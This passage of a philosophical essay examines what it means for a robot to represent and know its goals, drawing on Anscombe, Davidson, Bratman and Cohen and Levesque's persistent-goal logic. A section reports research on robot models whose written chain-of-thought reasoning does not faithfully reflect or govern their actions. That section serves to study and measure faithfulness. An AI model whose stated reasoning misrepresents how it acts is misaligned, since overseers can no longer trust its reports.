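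R1 handles a single brick fairly well without knowing its speed, position or orientation in advance. When a person moves the brick by hand, the arm adjusts. Kopp and Gärdenfors say that this makes the robot look intentional, especially to the person moving the brick. With two bricks on the belt, however, R1 often fails to grasp either. It seems to shift its attention randomly between them, although Kopp and Gärdenfors think it is more accurate to say that it has no attention at all.

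They propose that a robot needs attention to have even minimal intentionality, by which they mean a capacity to represent the world, and its own goals in particular. An attentive robot must be able to identify the relevant objects, select one, point its sensors at it and stay focused on it. This requires an internal marker for that object, and the marker, together with the value the robot places on the object, sets its goal. In a robot with such a marker, unlike R1, someone could switch the marker from one brick to the other, and the arm should follow.

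They compare R1 to a snake, which uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to follow it and touch to find its head. The snake has no single representation of the mouse. They suspect that a second mouse would confuse the snake too, but say they have no evidence for this. A cat, by contrast, can wait outside a hole for a mouse it can't see.

Their explanation of R1's failure is plausible, but the failure doesn't prove it. A planner with two chargers on its map could also dither if it kept switching between them, and it would represent a goal the whole time. They also give no failure rates for R1 and no results from the same arm with attention added.

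R1 may contain a small goal representation. It uses the camera over the belt to calculate how far the arm must move to centre the brick in the other camera's view. Kopp and Gärdenfors call this centring the system's goal, although they also say that R1 has no representation of goals. If the software stores the centre as a target, changing that target would make the arm stop to one side of the brick. That would show that R1 represents where a brick should appear in an image, but not that it represents having a particular brick in its gripper, which is the outcome that people watching would attribute to it.

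### A robot that sets cylinders upright

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a small robot as an example of a very simple agent. It moves around a table looking for cylinders that have fallen over and sets them upright. To do this, it must be able to detect how each cylinder is lying and adjust its movements to the cylinder's size, distance and direction.

An engineer could build such a robot in two ways. One version stores a target angle of 90 degrees between the cylinder and the table, measures the current angle, and moves its arm until it matches the target. The other version has a rule to grip any horizontal cylinder it finds and lift one end for two seconds. Both would stand every cylinder upright and then stop.

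In the version with a target angle, changing the target from 90 to 0 degrees makes the robot lay standing cylinders down. Changing it to 45 makes the robot start again repeatedly, because the cylinder falls over as soon as the robot lets go. The rule-based version has no target angle. An engineer could cut its lifting time to one second, but this would change the robot's movement without giving it a new outcome to reach. The cylinder would fall back, and the robot wouldn't try to hold it at the new angle.

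The description of the robot's task therefore shows that the robot is oriented towards a goal, but not whether it represents one. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts accounts on which a system represents a goal if it behaves in a certain pattern with accounts that require real internal representations. On behavioural accounts, often inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the two versions of the robot might count as the same. Kim and colleagues' definition fits better with the second kind of account because it mentions an "internal representation".

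### Brooks's robots

Some researchers think looking for internal representations is a mistake. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots don't need them. His subsumption architecture builds a robot from layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors more or less directly. A central model of the world takes effort to build and goes out of date, whereas a robot that keeps sensing the world always has current information.

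The best evidence for this was that the robots worked. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built on Brooks's principles, wandered through unprepared rooms in a department at MIT looking for soda cans, and seemed to anyone watching to have a purpose. According to Kopp and Gärdenfors, it headed for the bin only once it had grasped a can, so the can in its gripper set off the next behaviour and it needed no stored plan.

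Kopp and Gärdenfors reply that robots like Herbert aren't intentional because they have no internal representation of their goals, although they allow that Brooks's later robots might be. On its own, this reply only applies their criterion to Herbert. Brooks could agree that Herbert isn't intentional and say that it doesn't matter, since the robot collects cans anyway.

Herbert's method depends on its sensors picking up the right cue at the right time. If someone asked it to fetch the can it passed yesterday in a room that is now closed, nothing it could sense would distinguish that can from any other, so it would need to have stored something about the can. Brooks's robots, like the light-follower, are directed at outcomes without representing them, but they don't show that a robot can aim for something absent without an internal state that represents it.

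Even if Herbert doesn't represent a goal, it may still be an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency.

### Van Gelder and the steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a more general argument using James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine spins a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

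Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates how far to turn the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without these separate steps. The engine's speed changes the angle of the arms, and the angle changes the speed, continuously and at the same time. He argued that the angle doesn't represent the speed, and that minds might work more like the governor than the computer.

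One reply is that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it varies with the speed and the machine uses it to control the valve. But a goal representation would have to stand for the desired speed, and the angle only tracks the actual speed. The best candidate for representing the desired speed is the length of the linkage, a metal rod. If a mechanic adjusts that length, the valve will be more or less open at each angle of the arms, and the engine will settle at a different speed. The length of the linkage therefore seems to pass the editing test for a goal.

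Accepting this result also means accepting the odd conclusion that the light-follower's sensor brackets represent a direction, since tilting the sensors to one side would make the robot steer to keep the lamp off-centre instead of straight ahead. Someone who rejects the result needs to explain why a thermostat's dial is different. A dial is a separate setting that people can change while the rest of the mechanism runs as before, whereas the rod and brackets are parts of the mechanism. This difference is real but not sharp, because some governors have an adjustable spring that works much like a dial.

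The governor and the thermostat are borderline cases, which limits what we can conclude about robots from van Gelder's example. The governor works without a separate record of the engine's speed because the engine is always turning its spindle. A charger behind a wall has no such connection to the planner's wheels, so something inside the planner has to represent the charger.

### Goals as attractors

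Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give an account of goals that doesn't require anything to encode them. On their view, a goal is a temporary attractor in the whole system of body, brain and surroundings. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The goal pulls behaviour towards itself, then dissolves once the system reaches it, and other attractors take over.

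They acknowledge that attractors alone can't be goals. If a system's goal were whatever state it ended up in, it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore require persistence and plasticity, under other names, and add conditions on how the behaviour begins and ends. After a failure, the system must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or abandon it for another that makes sense given its wider aims. Someone who can't find ginger ale in the fridge might try a shop, then a café, then settle for iced tea. Blind repetition doesn't count, so the blue-minimizing robot, which fires at the same hologram every time it enters the room, would fail this requirement.

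Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the memory of earlier movements, which pulls the infant towards A, and short-term memory of where the toy went, which pulls the infant towards B.

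Their explanation may well be right, but it doesn't remove representation. A short-term memory of a hidden toy looks very much like an internal state that stands for something the infant can't see. They also require behaviour to be sensitive to how far the system is from satisfying its goal, which is close to requiring a comparison between the present and an outcome. They say that different theorists could describe this sensitivity as a disposition, a representation of a future state or a "virtuality", so part of the disagreement is about which word to use.

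Okasha's problem of nonexistent goals is harder for their account. They describe a musician who still trains to play in a famous concert hall after it has been demolished, and say the hall can continue to act as an attractor. But the hall no longer exists, so, as with the salmon's dried-up stream, whatever guides the training must be somewhere else, most plausibly in the musician's memories and plans.

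Barandiaran and Rama also deny that artefacts have genuine purposes, because a designer or user gives an artefact its goal, whereas a living agent's goals help to maintain that agent. On this view, the planner would have no genuine purpose, however much information it stored. But their objection is about where the goal comes from and what depends on it for the robot, so someone could accept it and still agree that the planner represents where it is going.

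## What it means for a robot to know its goal

The planner knows its goal in Kim and colleagues' sense of the word, because the location it stores keeps it on course for the charger. In everyday use, the word often implies more. A person who knows her goal can usually tell others what it is, recognises it as hers and can ask whether it is worth pursuing.

### Four senses of "know"

In the minimal sense, a robot knows its goal if it uses a representation of that goal to steer, as the planner does but the light-follower does not.

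To represent a goal as its own, a robot must also be able to tell it apart from the goals of others. Suppose three delivery robots share a building, and each stores a table of all three destinations. Robot 2 drives towards the destination in row 2 and uses the other rows only to predict the other robots' routes and avoid collisions. Only the row number marks the goal as robot 2's own, and this implies no awareness of a self. A planner that stores only one destination has nothing to contrast it with, so it steers by its goal without marking it as its own.

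Reporting a goal is a separate ability. If an engineer connects a screen to the planner's destination entry, the screen shows "Going to charger" and changes to "Going to door" when someone edits the entry. Without a screen, the planner can't report anything. A speaker that played "I am going to the charger" wouldn't give the wanderer this ability, because the recording would be the same whatever the robot was doing.

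A robot might also be able to assess its goal and reject it. For example, a robot sent to fetch a box from a flooded basement could compare the errand with a standing requirement to stay dry, and abandon the errand. The planner has nothing to compare its destination with, so it would keep computing routes. But the basement robot only compares one goal with another and doesn't question the requirement to stay dry. Kim and colleagues suggest that more advanced robot autonomy could rest on the ability to reflect on and criticise choices, but they don't make this a condition of intentional autonomy.

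All four robots in the table steer by a goal representation, but otherwise their abilities vary independently:

| Robot | Steers by its goal | Marks it as its own | Reports it | Can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planner with a screen | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delivery robot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Basement robot | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Whether the minimal sense is knowledge

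Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. On this view, a woman knows that the charger is in the corner if she believes it, it is true and she has good reason to believe it. Many philosophers now think these conditions are not enough, but nearly all agree that nobody can know something false.

The planner's stored location roughly corresponds to a belief about where the charger is. If someone moves the charger, the planner no longer knows where it is, but it still knows its goal in the minimal sense. A belief about the goal would have to be something like "my goal is to reach the charger", and the planner can have the goal without any such belief.

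Knowing how to do something looks more promising in one respect, because people can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain it. But if reliable success were enough for knowing how, the light-follower would qualify without representing anything. A robot can also have a goal without knowing how to reach it, as when someone gives the planner a destination and an empty map.

It would therefore be more accurate to say that a robot "has and uses a representation of its goal" than that it "knows its goal". Kim and colleagues still have a reason to use the word "know", which is to separate pursuing a goal from reaching it by accident. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe also made the agent's knowledge central to the difference between what people do intentionally and what merely happens.

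### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when it is used to ask for a reason for acting. A man who is asked why he is sawing a plank and answers "to make a shelf" accepts the question. A woman who hums on a train without noticing would reject it by saying "I didn't know I was doing that". The question also fails to apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of a muscle as someone falls asleep. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" has not rejected the question, because a person can do something intentionally without any further purpose.

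One action can have many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. Anscombe imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house's water supply. He is moving his arm, pumping, refilling the supply and poisoning the people in the house, and he does each in order to do the next. We can find this order by repeatedly asking him "Why?" If the pump also squeaks and he hasn't noticed, he is making it squeak, but not intentionally.

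The agent must therefore know what he is doing, and Anscombe thinks he normally knows it without observation. He can say that he is pumping without looking at his arm, just as people can say whether their legs are crossed. But he may be wrong about what is happening, since the pipe could be broken. Anscombe rejects the idea that he knows his intention from the inside and learns the rest by looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she also warns against the opposite view, that people really do, in the intentional sense, whatever they think they are doing.

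### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe's own solution starts with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but they relate to the basket differently. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998), an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, explains that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. If butter is on the shopper's list and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, not in his list.

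Anscombe calls the agent's knowledge "practical" and, following Thomas Aquinas, describes it as "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. An efficient cause, by contrast, makes something happen, as the blow of an axe makes a tree fall.

In *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, Schwenkler gives the example of Vashti, who moves her hand to crack an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. The example illustrates a reading of Anscombe on which Vashti's movements form a single action because she understands them as means to an end, a connection that the movements alone would not provide. Schwenkler thinks this account is incomplete because practical knowledge also guides the action as it happens, by letting Vashti make sure that she is doing what she means to do. He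 argues that knowledge that guides action in this way can be practical even when it comes from perception. He therefore denies that people must always know without observation what they are intentionally doing.

Anscombe also discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it. If nobody carries out his orders, it is unclear how he could know what is being done. Ozaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell's answer that the man has knowledge only if what he says is happening really is happening.

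### How much of this a planner could meet

An engineer could program the planner to answer "Why?" by saying that it is turning left to get to the doorway, and going to the doorway to get to the charger. These answers would give the order in which the planner's search connected the steps, much as Vashti's answers give the order of her steps. But the planner would soon run out of answers. Anscombe holds that we can keep asking someone what she wants a thing for until she describes what is desirable about it. The engineer could add "to keep the battery above 20%" as a final answer, but the planner would not see anything desirable in a charged battery.

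The planner could also report its destination without using its sensors, by reading its own memory. But its memory would only show what it plans to do, not what it is doing. If its wheels are spinning on a wet floor while it tries to drive to the charger, it needs its sensors to detect that it isn't moving. Schwenkler's version of practical knowledge therefore suits the planner better than Anscombe's, because the planner uses its sensor readings to make its next correction.

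The planner comes closest to practical knowledge in how it uses its stored goal. When the robot's position doesn't match the destination entry, the robot moves, so the entry works like the shopper's list. The map is more like the detective's list, because the software changes it when the sensors detect a new wall.

The stored plan is clearly an efficient cause of the wheels' movements, but it is harder to say whether it is also a formal cause. It might be, if a left turn's place in the plan is what makes it part of a trip to the charger rather than a way of avoiding a wall. But on Schwenkler's reading, Anscombe holds that only practical reason can connect movements as means and ends. To meet this condition, the planner's map search would have to count as practical reasoning, and her account of human action doesn't settle whether it does.

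### Davidson's carbon copier

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes, to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know, and isn't confident, that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson thought, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. If Davidson is right, Anscombe is wrong that people must know they are doing something to do it intentionally.

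One reply is that the man only intends to try, and he does know that he is trying. *Towards a convincing account of intention* (Conradie, 2014) defends a related view, that an intention combines a favourable attitude towards doing something with the belief that one will try to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for such replies. Someone who tries and fails doesn't seem to have done what he intended, and a forgetful person who intends to post some bills may not believe that she will try. Other philosophers weaken the requirement from belief to confidence, so that a person who intends to do something need only be more confident of doing it than she would otherwise be.

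Michael Thompson and Will Small defend Anscombe by dividing the example into two cases. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls them the mundane copier and the desperate copier. The mundane copier checks the stack after writing. If only seven sheets are marked, he writes again on the remaining three. He knows throughout that he is making ten copies, just as a driver can know that she is driving to a friend's house even while taking a wrong turn. The desperate copier gets only one attempt, so he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. Thompson and Small reply that if he succeeds, he succeeds by luck, like someone who wins a lottery, so he does not make the copies intentionally.

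Kirley objects that this confuses surprising success with lucky success. Someone who wins a dice game by rolling anything but a four wins by luck, even though the odds were five in six and the win was no surprise. A nervous dancer who has mastered a difficult move may be surprised to get it right on stage, but she still does it intentionally because she is using a skill. The desperate copier may have a similar skill, even if he doubts it.

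Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, replace the copier with the baseball player Albert Pujols, whose skill is beyond doubt. He batted .359 in 2003, when the average major-league player batted .263. They argue that he got many of his hits intentionally, but that he couldn't have known during a swing that he was getting one, because most of his attempts failed. A person knows something only if he couldn't easily have been wrong about it, but he can do something intentionally even when he could easily have failed. Their example is stronger than Davidson's because years of practice explain Pujols's success, which makes it hard to compare to winning a lottery.

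None of this contradicts the definition of intentional autonomy, because even the desperate copier knows what his goal is. He is unsure only whether he is achieving it, and Kim and colleagues require an agent to know its goal, not to know that it is succeeding. Similarly, a robot arm that picks up a wet glass in four attempts out of ten can know its goal, in the minimal sense, in all ten.

### Robots that write out their plans

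Some recent robots produce sentences about what they are going to do. They run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The reasoning versions first write a short text, called a chain of thought, about the scene and the next movement. This text looks like an answer to Anscombe's question, but it may not govern the movement that follows.

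A model's written plan often doesn't match the physical outcome of its actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this mismatch the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" and attributes most task failures to the model's failure to execute its plan. If the text "pick up the cup" was guiding the arm and the arm missed, the robot resembles a shopper who took the wrong item. If the text had no influence on the arm, it was only an inaccurate description of what the robot did.

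*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this influence by changing the objects named in a model's instruction, its reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The model, DeepThinkVLA, has 2.9 billion parameters and writes new reasoning before every ten actions. It carried out ten simulated tabletop tasks in a single scene, so the camera image alone could not show which task the instruction called for. The researchers ran 600 episodes under each condition.

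| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate compared with unaltered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Altered | 20.8 points lower |
| Altered | Written by the model from the altered instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Altered | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to an altered instruction, or about 56%, and all ten tasks moved in the predicted direction. This recovery is better evidence than the 20.8-point fall, because altered text might lower the success rate just by disrupting the model, but correct text could raise it only if its content directed the robot towards the right object. By the editing test, the text is therefore at least part of the robot's goal representation.

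The reasoning probably does not fully determine the robot's movements. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the runs with correct reasoning would fall only 5 to 15 points short of the unaltered runs. The gap was larger, most likely because the wrong instruction continued to influence the movements directly. Part of the gap may also come from the method of inserting the text, whose effect on success they did not measure. The relative influence of reasoning and instruction also varies between models. They cite an earlier experiment that paired reasoning with mismatched instructions, in which the model GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

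Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chooses its action. On 200 samples, they compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. After reinforcement learning, the model often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because it shows that driving can improve when the written reasoning does not, but it doesn't show what caused the driving.

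Their formal standard for faithfulness is a strict intervention test. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera input must not be able to keep it in its lane through any other route. DeepThinkVLA probably falls short of a comparable standard, since its instruction seems to affect its movements without passing through the reasoning.

Because such interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the movement are consistent. Using its scores as a reward improved faithfulness by 4% over a model trained to align its reasoning with its actions, and by 18% over one trained only to reduce path errors. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could choose its path by some other process and still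 write reasoning that fits it.

### What language models report about themselves

Researchers have also asked whether language models can describe their own dispositions. This work bears only indirectly on robots, because it is about chatbots and similar systems, and more about how they tend to respond than about their goals.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) builds on an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in a certain way and found that they could describe the behaviour without being trained to do so. The later work reproduced this effect with a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change to a network's weights that this training method allows. Adding a single fixed pattern to the network's internal activity recovered the full behavioural effect. The patterns differed between domains, which counts against a general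 ability of models to inspect their own behaviour.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more sceptical, and concludes that what models say about themselves is generic. Training a model to predict its own behaviour makes its predictions more accurate, but also changes the behaviour. The model may then accurately describe how it behaved before training but not how it behaves now, so researchers have to measure its behaviour again.

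On one test, training also made the models behave more like typical language models, so an average across many models became a better predictor too. That average uses no information about the specific model being predicted. Suppose a model's self-predictions improve by 12 points and the average's predictions improve by 9. Only the remaining 3 points could reflect something the model has learned about itself.

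An accurate self-report need not involve knowledge that guides action. A camera on the ceiling could follow the wanderer, extrapolate its path and send a sentence to a speaker on the robot. Whenever the wanderer happened to be rolling towards the charger, the speaker would play "I am heading for the charger". The sentence would be true, but it would only describe the robot's movement, as the detective's list only describes what is in the basket. Cutting the speaker's cable would not change where the robot goes. The silent planner is the reverse case, since it steers by its goal without reporting anything.

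Two edits can distinguish these cases. If changing the stored goal also changes the report, the report depends on the goal. If changing the report makes the robot's movements change to match, the report helps steer the robot. The planner with a screen passes only the first test, because writing "door" on the screen doesn't change its stored destination. DeepThinkVLA passes the second to a considerable extent, so its written reasoning helps steer its behaviour, unlike the screen's message.

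## Theories of intention and what the robot definition takes from them

Kim and colleagues don't say which theory of intention they have in mind, and philosophers have proposed several. Conradie describes how Donald Davidson responded to the shortcomings of Anscombe's account, and Michael Bratman responded to Davidson's. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque then turned several of Bratman's ideas into a logic for designing artificial agents. Each of these theories requires something that the robot definition leaves out.

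### Davidson: a desire and a belief that cause the action

In 1963, Davidson argued that people act intentionally when they act for a reason, and that a reason consists of a desire and a belief. Suppose a woman wants a warmer room and believes closing the window will warm it. Her desire and belief rationalise closing the window, meaning that they show why it seemed worth doing to her.

A desire and belief can rationalise an action without being the reason the person acted. The woman may also want to shut out her neighbour's music and know that closing the window will do that. Both desires make sense of what she did, but she may have closed it only because of the cold. Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the desire and belief that caused her to act, though many philosophers at the time thought that reasons couldn't be causes.

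In the planner, a requirement to keep the battery above 20% could serve as the desire and the map as the belief. Storing both would not be enough if they didn't cause any movement, as with the wanderer's unconnected map. Davidson's causal condition therefore resembles the requirement that a goal representation steer the robot. He also recognised that a desire and a belief can cause behaviour in the wrong way, so that it isn't intentional.

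This theory explains actions that are under way, but people also intend things they haven't started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book, so there is no action yet that a desire and belief could have caused. In 1978, Davidson accepted that such "pure intending" is a distinct state, and that the same kind of state is present when the person acts.

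He identified this state with an all-out judgement. A desire corresponds to a conditional judgement, such as "in so far as this cake is sweet, eating it is desirable". The same person can also judge that, in so far as the cake is unhealthy, eating it is undesirable. These judgements don't contradict each other because each is based on only one feature of the cake. An all-out judgement would be that eating the cake is desirable, without the "in so far as".

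Suppose a robot's low battery gives the charger a score of 7 and a late parcel gives the door a score of 4. Each score counts in favour of a destination, as a conditional judgement does. The step that compares the scores and writes "charger" in the destination entry would correspond to the all-out judgement.

Defining intention as a judgement about which option is best causes a problem when two chargers are equally near and equally good. If intending to go to a charger means judging it better than the alternatives, the robot can't intend to go to either. If it means judging it at least as good, the robot intends to go to both. People deal with such ties by picking one option and sticking to it, and a judgement about which option is best doesn't explain how they do that.

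### Bratman: intentions as parts of plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that intentions are distinct states of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. People settle in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and then arrange other activities around that decision. He therefore starts with intentions for the future, which are usually parts of larger plans.

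Suppose that at noon the planner settles on charging at 3 p.m. On Bratman's theory, this should affect its reasoning in three ways. It now has to work out how to get to the charger by 3. It has a reason to exclude incompatible options, so it can turn down a 3 p.m. errand at the other end of the building without comparing all its options again. And it should resist reconsidering whether to charge unless something relevant has changed.

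Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, uses a trip to the cinema to show how intention differs from desire. Someone may want to see a film tonight, know where it is showing, and spend the evening at home reading a novel without ever losing the desire. Nothing is wrong with her desire. If she intended to see the film and nothing interfered, she would normally at least try to go.

Plans must be consistent to coordinate activities. Bratman says he can rationally desire both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. His standard, which he calls strong consistency, requires that a person could carry out all of their intentions together if their beliefs were true.

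He doesn't think that intending to do something requires believing that one will succeed. A forgetful person can plan to post bills, and a cyclist can plan to stop at a bookshop, even if they know they may forget. Marušić and Schwenkler take the opposite view in *Intending is Believing*, where they argue that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

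### Aiming at a target without intending to hit it

Bratman also imagines a person playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and guiding a missile towards a target in each. The games are difficult. The player gets a reward for hitting either target, but the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this, but tries for both because it improves his chances of hitting one. He then hits target 1 through skill, in just the way he was trying to.

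Bratman thinks the player hits target 1 intentionally without intending to hit either target. He argues that if the player intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard with each hand. Having both intentions while believing he can't hit both targets would make the player irrational, but his strategy is sensible. The player may intend only to try for each target.

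One could object that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, not target 1 in particular. Bratman replies that target 1 separately guides one of the player's hands, and that the player stops trying to hit it when he sees that he has hit that target. The objection would be more plausible if the player had fired a single shot at two targets close together.

A two-armed robot could play these games with a stored target for each arm. It would use each target to correct that arm's aim, and changing one target would redirect only the corresponding arm. By the standards of Kim and colleagues, the robot would be oriented towards both targets and know both goals. In Bratman's terms, it would be trying to hit each target without intending to hit either. Kim and colleagues' definition seems closer to Bratman's account of acting intentionally than to his account of intending.

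### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, build a definition of intention from beliefs, goals, actions and time. Their central idea is that an agent is committed to a goal if it will give the goal up only under certain conditions. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their logic and proposes repairs to it. The definitions use these expressions, where *x* is an agent, *p* and *q* are statements and *a* is an action:

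| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BEL *x* *p* | *x* believes *p*: it is true in every course of events that *x* considers possible |
| GOAL *x* *p* | *p* is true in every course of events that *x* has chosen |
| ¬*p* | *p* is false |
| *p* ∨ *q* | At least one of *p* and *q* is true |
| □*p* | *p* is true now and always will be |
| LATER *p* | *p* is false now but will be true at some point |
| BEFORE *p* *q* | If *q* ever becomes true, *p* becomes true no later than that |
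| HAPPENS *a* | *a* is what happens next |
| DONE *x* *a* | *x* has just done *a* |
| *p*?; *a* | *p* is true, and then *a* happens |

The definition of a persistent goal, written P-GOAL *x* *p*, has three parts, all of which must hold:

1. The agent has chosen that *p* will be true later: GOAL *x* (LATER *p*).
2. The agent believes that *p* is false now: BEL *x* ¬*p*.
3. The agent won't stop having the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true: BEFORE ((BEL *x* *p*) ∨ (BEL *x* □¬*p*)) ¬(GOAL *x* (LATER *p*)).

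Let *x* be the planner and *p* the statement "the planner is at the charger". The robot is in cell 4 of the seven-cell corridor, and the charger is in cell 7. When the robot's battery runs low, the software writes "cell 7" in the destination entry. The robot now has the goal of being at the charger later, and it believes, based on its position reading, that it isn't there yet.

On the way to the charger, the robot finds a person blocking the corridor, gets kicked off course, and receives a request to collect a parcel. None of these events leads the planner to believe that the robot has reached the charger or never will. To have a persistent goal, the planner must therefore keep the charger as its destination through all of them.

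The robot may drop the goal when its position reading matches cell 7, even if a faulty sensor gave the wrong reading, because the condition concerns what the robot believes. It may also drop the goal if it learns that someone has scrapped the only charger. A locked door wouldn't be enough, because □¬*p* means that the robot will never be at the charger, and someone may unlock the door tomorrow. Software usually gives up sooner than the definition allows, after a fixed time.

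The third part of the definition describes the robot's future, which has an odd result. Suppose the planner is driving to the charger at 2:50 and an engineer changes its destination to "door" at 2:55. The planner loses its goal without believing either that it has reached the charger or that it never will. So by the definition, it had no persistent goal at 2:50, even though it would have been driving the same way if nobody had later changed its destination. Creel notes that an agent needn't be aware of this part of the definition and can be wrong about its own commitments.

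Cohen and Levesque also allow goals that depend on a reason. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) contrasts this relativised commitment with the "fanatical" kind described so far. If the planner is going to the charger because it believes someone wants it there, it can drop the goal when it stops believing this. The engineer's edit would then be compatible with commitment if it changed the robot's belief as well as its destination.

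### Side effects

The GOAL expression is broader than the everyday word "goal". If the robot has chosen to drive to the charger and believes that driving will wear down its tyres, then tyre wear is also a GOAL, because it happens in every course of events the robot has chosen.

Bratman gives a similar example, in which a marathon runner knows she will wear down her sneakers. She doesn't intend to, and one sign of this is that she isn't looking for ways to do so. By contrast, if she intends to reach the track by 9 a.m., she will work out how to get there.

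Cohen and Levesque exclude many side effects by requiring persistence. Suppose the robot learns that the corridor has a new carpet, so this trip won't wear down its tyres, though later trips may. It stops having tyre wear as a GOAL without believing that its tyres are worn or that they never will be, so it was never committed to wearing them down. But if there is no carpet and the robot finds its tyres worn when it reaches the charger, tyre wear may satisfy all three parts of the definition. Creel says the persistent goal solves the problem in many cases but not perfectly, as Cohen and Levesque admit.

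### Believing that the action is about to happen

A persistent goal can come true by accident. Suppose that the planner backs away from a chair and its contacts happen to click into the charger. It is now at the charger, so its goal is satisfied. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action is stricter:

(INTEND₁ *x* *a*) ≡ (P-GOAL *x* [DONE *x* (BEL *x* (HAPPENS *a*))?; *a*])

To intend to dock, the planner must be committed to having docked immediately after believing that it was about to dock. The belief requirement excludes docking accidentally or unknowingly. If the planner backs into the charger without believing that it is about to dock, it has docked, but its intention to dock is still unfulfilled.

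Taken literally, this means the planner should leave the charger and dock again on purpose. People don't usually do this. Someone who means to switch off a lamp and knocks the switch with her elbow doesn't turn it back on so that she can switch it off deliberately. She was presumably committed to having the lamp off, and perhaps the planner should be committed to being charged. A relativised intention would also solve the problem, since the robot could give up docking once it no longer believed it needed to charge.

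The belief requirement is also hard to meet. A robot arm that expects to grasp a wet glass in four attempts out of ten doesn't believe, before any attempt, that it is about to succeed. So even when it does succeed, it doesn't fulfil an intention, in this sense, to grasp the glass.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an outcome separately from intending an action. Just before acting, the agent must believe that some series of its own actions will bring about the outcome, though it needn't have settled on every step. It also must not have chosen that the series it then carries out should fail to bring about the outcome.

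### Singh's objections

According to Creel, Munindar Singh showed that the logic permits some absurd results. Suppose the planner has a persistent goal of being at the charger, never believes it is there when it isn't, and never comes to believe that getting there is impossible. Cohen and Levesque also assume that agents don't keep trying forever, so the planner must eventually drop the goal. It can do so only if it believes it is at the charger. Since that belief can't be false, the planner must reach the charger.

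The proof doesn't use any facts about the planner's wheels, so these assumptions would still imply that the robot reaches the charger even if its motors were unplugged. Singh's own example was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. By the theorem, he would get there without anyone trying to bring it about. In reality, a robot without motors would violate one of the assumptions, for instance by giving up while the charger was still reachable in principle. But the example shows that a persistent goal is defined by when an agent may drop it, not by anything the agent does to achieve it.

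Singh also found a problem with repeated actions. To get from cell 4 to cell 7, the planner must move forward one cell three times. After it knowingly makes the first move, it believes that it has just moved forward. But a persistent goal must be something the agent currently believes is false, so the planner can't intend to move forward again. Creel fixes this by including the expected result in the intention. The robot can intend to move forward and arrive in cell 6, because it hasn't done that yet.

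### One cycle of a belief-desire-intention robot

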